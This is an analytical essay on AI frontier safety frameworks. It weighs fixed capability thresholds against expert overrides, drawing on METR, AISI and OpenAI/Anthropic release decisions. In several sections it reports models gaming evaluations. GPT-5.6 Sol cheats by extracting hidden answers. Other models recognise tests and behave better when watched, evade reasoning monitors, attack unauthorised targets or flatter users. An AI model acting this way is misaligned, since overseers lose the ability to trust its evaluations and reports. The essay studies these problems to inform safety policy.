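A company that sets aside its framework because AI is changing at an unprecedented rate is making the argument from novelty. The first premise of that argument is that a rule is reliable only in situations like those it was fitted to. That premise needs rewording here, because nobody fitted capability thresholds to past releases. A threshold works as long as models don't improve much between rounds of testing, the tests can detect the dangerous ability, and models behave in use as they did in testing. People who speak of unprecedented change may mean that any one of these assumptions has failed, and the right response depends on which one.

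A model passes when its results stay below the threshold, so that the framework permits release, and fails when they reach it. (So a model can pass by being bad at something, such as hacking.)

### Fast growth along a trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen along a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. A line with that slope, drawn from the 136.6 points of OpenAI's o1-mini, reaches about 153 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. (Epoch drew its line afterwards, so the match shows that growth was regular, not that anyone predicted it.)

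Growth like this is fast, but a framework can allow for it. If the aim is to retest before the best score rises another 7 points, the framework can require tests every six months. It can also set the threshold a margin below the level of concern. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, similarly relied on a trend when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already found that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let a model automate AI research or spread out of control. The new model's results were on trend, so METR treated it as another low-risk improvement.

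Trends can also change. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A forecast that kept the old pace would have been 3.5 points too low after six months. An error that small is hard to notice when the margin of error for a single model can span 5 points, as it does for o1-mini. After two years the forecast would have been 14 points too low, nearly a year's progress at the new pace.

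Hacking ability has been less regular. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold in a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. It was unclear, the paper said, whether they were isolated jumps or the start of a faster trend. The February estimate had looked solid because leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but that check can't show how well the next model will perform.

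AISI also tested a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development. This version completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks, which no model, including the earlier version, had done before. A framework that requires new tests only for models with new names would not have required the test that showed this improvement.

The pace may also look different from inside a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure includes models Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the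 public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had doubts about the figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But a framework that sets its testing dates by the public trend could still fall behind a company's own models. Requiring tests at fixed intervals during development can address this without letting anyone decide each release case by case.

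### Tests that run out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the model's results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

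Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 8 hours and a model completes 90 per cent of them. Its horizon is 24 hours if $k$ is 2, 72 hours if $k$ is 1, and 648 hours if $k$ is a half. Only longer tasks could show which value of $k$ is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accordingly warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Even the long tasks METR does have are a weak basis for a threshold. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took 8 hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. With the revision, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but it had also changed its testing software and fitted the new trend to fewer models. Two months later, METR (2026) suggested that correcting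 for errors in the task lengths could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

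| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

If a framework had put its threshold at 40 hours, the model would have passed on the first row and failed on the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's top threshold for self-improvement. That may well have been right, but it shows that experts tend to rely largely on the trend when a test stops giving reliable results, and two of the models AISI had tested that spring had just departed from a trend.

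Models can also go from failing a test to nearly solving it before anyone revises the rule that uses it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

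The early scores had partly reflected the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well once it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at full effort. Nobody uses these games to decide whether a model is dangerous, but a low score on a test of dangerous ability could also come from a poor harness, and a criminal with a better one would find the ability that the test missed.

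### Models that recognise a test

A different problem arises when a model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported that they had tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding that they had broken a rule. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13 per cent of tests before the training and 0.4 per cent after. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this belief, models behaved better if they believed they were being tested. So part of the improvement may have come from models recognising tests, and that part would not carry over to ordinary use.

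This makes good results hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer of these faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

The next results fitted that description. OpenAI had built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task attacks targets it has no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may be better behaved, or it may recognise that it is being tested. We would expect a score of zero in either case.

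Evidence from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document, which reports that the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to check that the model was not doing badly on purpose. Such a check is less useful when a model's written reasoning reveals less.

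### Why a pass loses more than a fail

The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours. Completing it shows that a model can do 12-hour tasks, but no result on the set could show that a model can't do 40-hour ones. If a framework requires models to stay below a 40-hour threshold, every model will pass this test, however capable it is. A model that reaches a 10-hour threshold still fails, even if it has also completed every task in the set.

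Similarly, a model that recognises a test can hide an ability or behave well only during the test, but it can't easily write a working cyberattack that is beyond its ability.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent. Now suppose three in four dangerous models recognise the test and behave themselves. The test catches only 20 per cent of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance only to 8.2 per cent. A fail still means that the model is dangerous. (Nobody knows the real figures.)

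That difference can change the decision. If a wrongful release is as bad as 30 weeks of needless delay, a one-week hold is justified when the chance of trouble is at least about 3 per cent. The pass used to put the chance below that threshold, but no longer does. It still rules out a ten-week hold, which would need a chance of about 33 per cent.

The asymmetry depends on the test rarely flagging safe models. If it flags 5 per cent of them, 64 per cent of the models that fail are dangerous when no model recognises the test. That falls to 31 per cent when three in four dangerous models recognise it, because the test catches fewer dangerous models but still flags as many safe ones. A model can also cheat its way to a high score that is a poor measure of the ability being tested. The 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example, though cheating of that sort takes some skill and is worrying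 in itself.

A failed test can also exaggerate the danger if its tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. None involves other agents, few limit resources, and very few penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on such tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work. METR has partly addressed the complaint. For a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave models longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, when models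 designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

So a company can have good grounds for doubting a fail, but they need to concern the ability in question, and a general claim that benchmarks exaggerate isn't enough. A model that can't design a useful experiment may still be able to break into a hospital's computers. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them. Those are specific reasons to think that a model might do worse against a real target.

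### An objection to a release

Suppose a model has passed its tests, but a safety researcher at the company wants to stop its release. She has read the transcripts, and in several of them the model wrote that it was probably being tested. She thinks it will misbehave once released.

Meehl's four features of a good exception were an objective fact, a nearly perfect link with the outcome, no dependence on other facts, and no need for a doubtful theory. She does fairly well on the first. A colleague can search the same transcripts and count the remarks. (A model may also recognise a test without writing so, which means that a clean transcript proves little.)

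Her objection does badly on the rest. Many well-behaved models presumably recognise tests too. What happens after release also depends on who can use the model, what tools it has and who is monitoring it. To get from the remarks to the harm, she needs a theory of what the model will do when it thinks nobody is watching, and researchers disagree about that. As a forecast of harm, her objection is closer to the mother-figure example than to the broken leg.

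But she could make the more modest claim that the tests didn't measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The transcripts are almost enough to establish that, and she wouldn't need to take a view on the model's goals. Her colleagues could then make the tests harder to recognise and see whether the results change. Her claim is a good reason to suspend the pass for a week or two, but not to cancel the release.

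Experts also object that a new model is a different kind of thing from the last one. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called GPT-6 Astra a "step change", in a comment that OpenAI published as praise. He had scores to support this, so the fact is objective enough. But its link to danger is unclear, because being good at unfamiliar puzzle games could make a model more dangerous or just more useful.

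A closer match to the broken leg would be an engineer discovering that the version about to be released is not the one the company tested, so the passing result belongs to a different model. Anyone can confirm this in minutes, and the two versions of Mythos Preview show how much the difference can matter. A sensible framework would cover this case in advance, but no framework will list every mishap of this kind.

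### Whether experts see further than the rule

Experts could still be worth following if they generally had a better idea of where AI was heading than the people who wrote the thresholds. Their forecasts don't suggest it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that the median expert had forecast a best score of 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Models had reached 33 per cent. (The institute added a caveat about the problem sets behind the two figures, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.)

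People closer to the work were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that the METR team that went into Anthropic had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated a factor of about 2.

Anthropic's staff may have erred the other way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. One person's productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress, and METR gave these answers very little weight. But someone who feels 12 times as productive may find it hard to believe that the models are improving only twice as fast.

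Naam thinks well-known forecasters have also been too bold. He says the length of real tasks that models could do reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He and the Forecasting Research Institute could both be right, since experts may underestimate how well models do on tests and overestimate how well they do at work.

None of these people was judging whether to release a particular model, and no one has a record of how such judgements turn out. But if experts tend to underestimate what the next model will score, then "it isn't capable enough to be dangerous yet" is the kind of judgement to trust least, and a framework shouldn't let it overrule a failed test. An expert who thinks a model is more capable than its tests suggest is at least not repeating the usual mistake, though Naam's evidence suggests she could still be wrong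 about what the model will do in practice.

### Should thresholds stay fixed?

A dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds illustrates the arguments on each side. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

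In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version of its report, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the twofold threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in November that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's findings by saying it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising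 a report on where the company stands against its policy.

People who think fixed thresholds age too fast can draw a strong argument from this. The line compares today's pace with an earlier one that may have been unusually slow, on tasks that may not matter most. More importantly, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the July models might have crossed the line and also that their catastrophic risks were low. If both are true, the line was not drawn where the danger starts, though METR calls it an early warning, which ought to come before the danger does. Scarce security staff might do more good elsewhere. AISI also nearly halved its estimated doubling time in three months, and scores on a puzzle test rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six. At that pace, it seems strange for a company to decide what to do with a model by using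 a number set last year by people who couldn't have imagined that model.

The same uncertainty is also an argument for fixed commitments. A company has more room to read evidence in its own favour when the evidence is unclear, as with an estimate of 1.9 and a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. This can matter even if everyone is honest, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that even a well-meaning government that chooses the best policy afresh each year can end up worse off than one that commits in advance, because people act on what they expect it to do later. Similarly, if a company's rivals and staff expect it to reconsider every threshold when the time comes, they may not prepare to meet any of them.

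Speed strengthens this argument because, as Rodriguez points out, if each model helps to build the next one sooner, people have less time to check that the current one is safe. A decision that takes a committee two months of debate is then more likely to come too late than one made in advance. Outsiders are also in a poor position to assess a company's judgement. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. McCandlish defends the removal as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public with a conclusion they can't check.

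Anthropic could have avoided much of the trouble with its line by deciding in advance how to treat a margin of error that includes 2. The rule could treat the line as crossed unless the whole margin lies below 2, or only if the whole margin lies above 2. On METR's figures, the line is crossed under the first version but not the second. Either version would work as a rule if chosen in advance, but a company that chooses between them after seeing the figures has, in effect, the power to add exceptions, which Schauer warned about.

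The critics are right that tests quickly become outdated, and a framework that names a particular test needs a date by which someone must replace that test. The purpose of a test changes much more slowly. A model that can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon will be as unwelcome in 2028 as it was in 2025. So when a test is old, a company has good reason to stop trusting a pass and to delay release until a better test exists. But to release a model despite a fail, the company needs to show what the test got wrong, as METR could when it found the stolen answers in GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts.

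## What AI developers did when rule and judgement diverged

In the best-known cases where an AI developer's rules and judgement diverged, no company openly released a model that its framework prohibited. Companies mostly used judgement to be more cautious than their rules required. When they wanted more freedom to release models, they changed the rule or read it narrowly.

Precaution clauses and rule changes are easily mistaken for overrides. Suppose a hospital's rule is to admit patients whose scans show a clot. A doctor who admits a man with a clear scan because he looks unwell to her overrides the rule. But if the rule also tells her to admit anyone whose scan is too blurred to read, she follows it by admitting such a patient. That part of the rule is a precaution clause, which settles what to do when the test is inconclusive. If the hospital announces that from next month only large clots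 will count, it has changed the rule, and its doctors can then send home a patient with a small clot without overriding it.

Patients can hold the hospital to its precaution clause, but they can't rely on the doctor's override in the same way because she is free not to repeat it.

### A launch that testers doubted

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

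According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally done well on the company's standard tests. It had also done well in an A/B test, which measures how a small group of users responds to the new version. But some of the experienced staff who try out each new model for OpenAI had said that this one felt slightly off. The company considered holding the update on those remarks alone, but launched it because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

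No written rule required OpenAI to launch. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered help for malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. The metrics therefore supported a launch, and OpenAI relied on them over its testers' contrary judgement.

None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, the problem that emerged, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. As a forecast, their objection was about as weak as the clinician's appeal to a mother-figure. But anyone at the company could have made a stronger objection before the launch. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests count the same ratings. People often reward agreeable answers, so a model that has learned to flatter them will tend to do well in a test of whether they like it. That was a good reason to discount the test result, and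 it didn't require anyone to forecast harm.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how often its testers are right. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the testers had found all five slightly off and only one went wrong, they would have been right one time in five. By the break-even formula, holding every update they doubted would then be worthwhile only if a bad launch were more than four times as bad as a needless hold. OpenAI also wrote the account knowing how the launch had ended, which makes an early warning look clearer than it was.

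Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on qualitative signs of them even when A/B tests look good. This makes testers' unease part of the rule, but doesn't settle how many testers have to be uneasy, or how strongly.

### Safeguards before proof

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

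Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. There was some reason for concern, because Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models did. The safeguards included programs that screen questions and answers for help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

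Anthropic was following a precaution clause in its rule when it treated Opus 4 as though the model had crossed the threshold, though the decision looks like an override because the company seems to have been stricter than the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force at the time, required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated long periods in which a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk, as was the case with Opus 4. Anthropic encouraged the override reading by calling the decision proactive and pointing out that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution.

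The clause makes sense because a passed test is weak evidence of safety when tests are unreliable. Following it also had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic could still release the model with more protection, which took some extra computing and meant that the screening programs occasionally blocked a harmless question. It said that it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. Eleven months later, it still found it hard to be confident whether a newer model had crossed the equivalent threshold, and it kept the protections in place.

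How strict a precaution clause is depends on who decides that the tests are inconclusive. Under version 2.2, this was up to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The policy also had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, while conceding that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A more cautious pair of executives might have declared the question open. The clause would then have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. (Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which serves a similar purpose.)

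OpenAI has also applied safeguards before it had proof that a model needed them. The upper thresholds in its framework are High and Critical. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in each model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and described the rating as a precaution.

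OpenAI presented these ratings as its own choice. Under its framework, a staff committee weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The caution came from judgement that the framework already allowed, so the ratings weren't overrides. But they gave outsiders less to rely on than Anthropic's clause did, because the committee was free to stop being cautious.

### A model held back when the policy allowed release

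On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. In tests the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help.

A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The text of the policy supports this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. None of them was about hacking. The previous version had listed hacking as an ability to keep assessing, and had even mentioned restricted access as a possible response,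 but it set no threshold either. (Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths from one incident or a billion dollars of damage. The footnote covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy.)

Anthropic held the model back even though the policy permitted a general release, which makes this the clearest override among these decisions. It is also the closest to a broken-leg case, because the rule omitted the model's skill at finding software flaws. Other people could verify that skill by examining the flaws it had found, and it takes no doubtful theory to see that criminals could use it too. But the skill was less certain to lead to disaster than a broken leg is to keep someone at home for the evening, since software companies might repair the flaws before anyone exploited them.

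Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* five days earlier. Version 3.1 added that the policy's commitments did not prevent the company from taking cautionary action in other circumstances, such as not releasing a model. Anthropic described this as a clarification that followed comments from readers. At the time of the announcement, the policy therefore expressly allowed the override but did not require it.

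An online discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, contains two readings of the footnote. One is that the policy failed to stop a dangerous release. The other is that the policy is for a different kind of danger, and the limited release dealt with a specific threat. Both could be right, since the thresholds may have worked as intended and still missed the ability that worried Anthropic most.

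A company that is cautious about a release can still be careless about its procedures. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses the company of missing its own policy's deadline for publishing an assessment of the model.

In June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and it gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. Holding back for about two months had therefore served its purpose, since it ended with a partial remedy.

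Unlike a broken leg, hacking skill isn't rare among new models, so Anthropic could now write a rule for it. But the changes it listed for the next three versions of its policy, up to July 2026, include no threshold for hacking. Under that policy, less careful managers could apparently have released a version of the model to everyone that blocked help with chemical and biological weapons but not with hacking.

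OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, so it may have been keeping that promise. But the promise set no threshold, and outsiders can't tell from the news report whether the company had any choice.

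### Rated Critical, then released

OpenAI was strict in rating GPT-6 Astra, the model before that one. Reuters reported that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out the model reaching the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model for cybersecurity. Two days later, the company began releasing the model to selected customers, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

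Reaching a threshold in OpenAI's framework triggers safeguards but doesn't by itself forbid release. A Critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as before launch. The rule therefore left OpenAI to decide whether refusing the dangerous requests reduced the risk enough, and it decided that this did.

The company used judgement both to act in August, before it was sure of the rating, and to let the release go ahead in September. The second judgement matters more and is harder for outsiders to check. Refusals protect the public only while users can't get round them, whereas anyone who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get hold of it.

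### When the rule itself changes

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic pledged to withdraw a model if it needed safeguards that the company couldn't provide and no interim measure was good enough, or to delete it if the problem was the risk of theft. The company would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause.

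Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. It said that if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Anthropic turned some of the more demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

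The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risks. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic says it fears, so the company may go ahead in that case. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, its board and an outside trust that helps oversee the company must both approve.

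Nobody overrode anything here. Anthropic said that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen, so it wasn't rescuing a particular model that the old pledge had blocked. A company that wants to relax a rule should do it this way, in public and before the case comes up. (On the same day, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. Nothing suggests that the old policy would have prevented this, but some of the people who approved the new one probably knew that a much stronger model was coming.)

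Critics object that Anthropic had promised not to do this at all. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers outside the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every such promise worthless. In the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A member of Anthropic's board used the same image to describe what the company no longer wanted.

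A pledge, like the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast, is useful only if it holds when the person who made it wants to get out. Competitive pressure was easy to foresee when Anthropic made its pledge in 2023, so critics can reasonably say that the pledge failed under the pressure it was meant to resist. Anthropic can answer that keeping a promise is wrong if it makes everyone less safe. Whether keeping this one would have done so depends on whether a pause by one company would slow the others, shame them into better safeguards, or have no effect. Anthropic's reasoning could be right, but no company has tried such a pause, so it is untested.

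Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included an exception for competition, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's normal requirements stand until a rival's release gives it grounds to relax them, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it has favourable evidence about its rivals. Because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, outsiders could count how often it used the exception.

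Smaller wording changes get less attention. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people were more likely to get around the model's safeguards by tricking them than by stealing the model.

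The system card for Mythos Preview discusses a threshold for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it, since they made such teams more productive in general. The company said the threshold was meant for a much larger effect, concluded that the model had not crossed it, and expected to revise the wording, which it did seven weeks later.

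Aristotle's judge does the same when he asks what the lawgiver would have said about the case. Here, though, one company is the lawgiver, the judge and the party that wants to release the model. Anthropic's reading may well be correct, because a threshold that any useful model crosses can't guide anyone. But it is difficult to tell whether a company is clarifying what it always meant or avoiding an answer it finds inconvenient.

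Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in this way. In April 2026 it specified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It also described the threshold as difficult to put into practice. Each revision ruled out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, five of them since February.

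### Judging from so few cases

Of these companies' seven release decisions, only the GPT-4o launch had an outcome that tests either side's judgement. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were all released with extra safeguards. If nobody has used them to make a weapon or carry out a major attack, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried. Nobody knows what would have happened if the held models had been released, just as nobody saw how the jailed defendants would have behaved if freed.

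Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, which have some choice over what they disclose. Announcing that a model is too powerful for the public warns people, but it also advertises the model. OpenAI published its account of GPT-4o after users had noticed the problem. It would have had little reason to write about a launch that went well despite testers' doubts, or about a hold that turned out to be pointless.

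So the record can't show whether developers' judgement is better than their rules. It does show that a rule can omit a very important ability, as Anthropic's did, and that a fault can produce good scores on the metrics that should detect it. One well-documented case is enough to show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do.

### Applying a one-way override

The table shows how a one-way override would have affected each decision. Staff could have used it to hold back a release, but never to approve a forbidden one.

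| Decision | Under a one-way override |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers could have held it, if they had the authority |
| ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 | Not needed, because the policy required the safeguards |
| High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex | Allowed |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Allowed |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Allowed, whether or not the framework required it |
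| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Allowed only if its safeguards met the framework's standard |
| Relaxing safeguards because a rival has | Forbidden, unless the framework already provides for it |
| Dropping the pledge to pause | Not covered, because the company changed the rule |

Anthropic has come close to such an arrangement. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could order fuller tests than the policy required, or limit further training of a model just below a threshold. Version 3.1 states more openly that the company can hold a model back. But by then the company had given up much of its duty to stop, so its executives had more discretion both to hold a model back and to go ahead.

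The GPT-4o case shows that it matters who has the power to delay a release. OpenAI's leaders could always have postponed the update, but the testers who had doubts could only advise them. A one-way override adds nothing if the only people who can stop a launch are the ones who want it. Giving many reviewers this power would cause needless delays, so a company might choose two or three people and let each hold a release for a fortnight while someone investigates.

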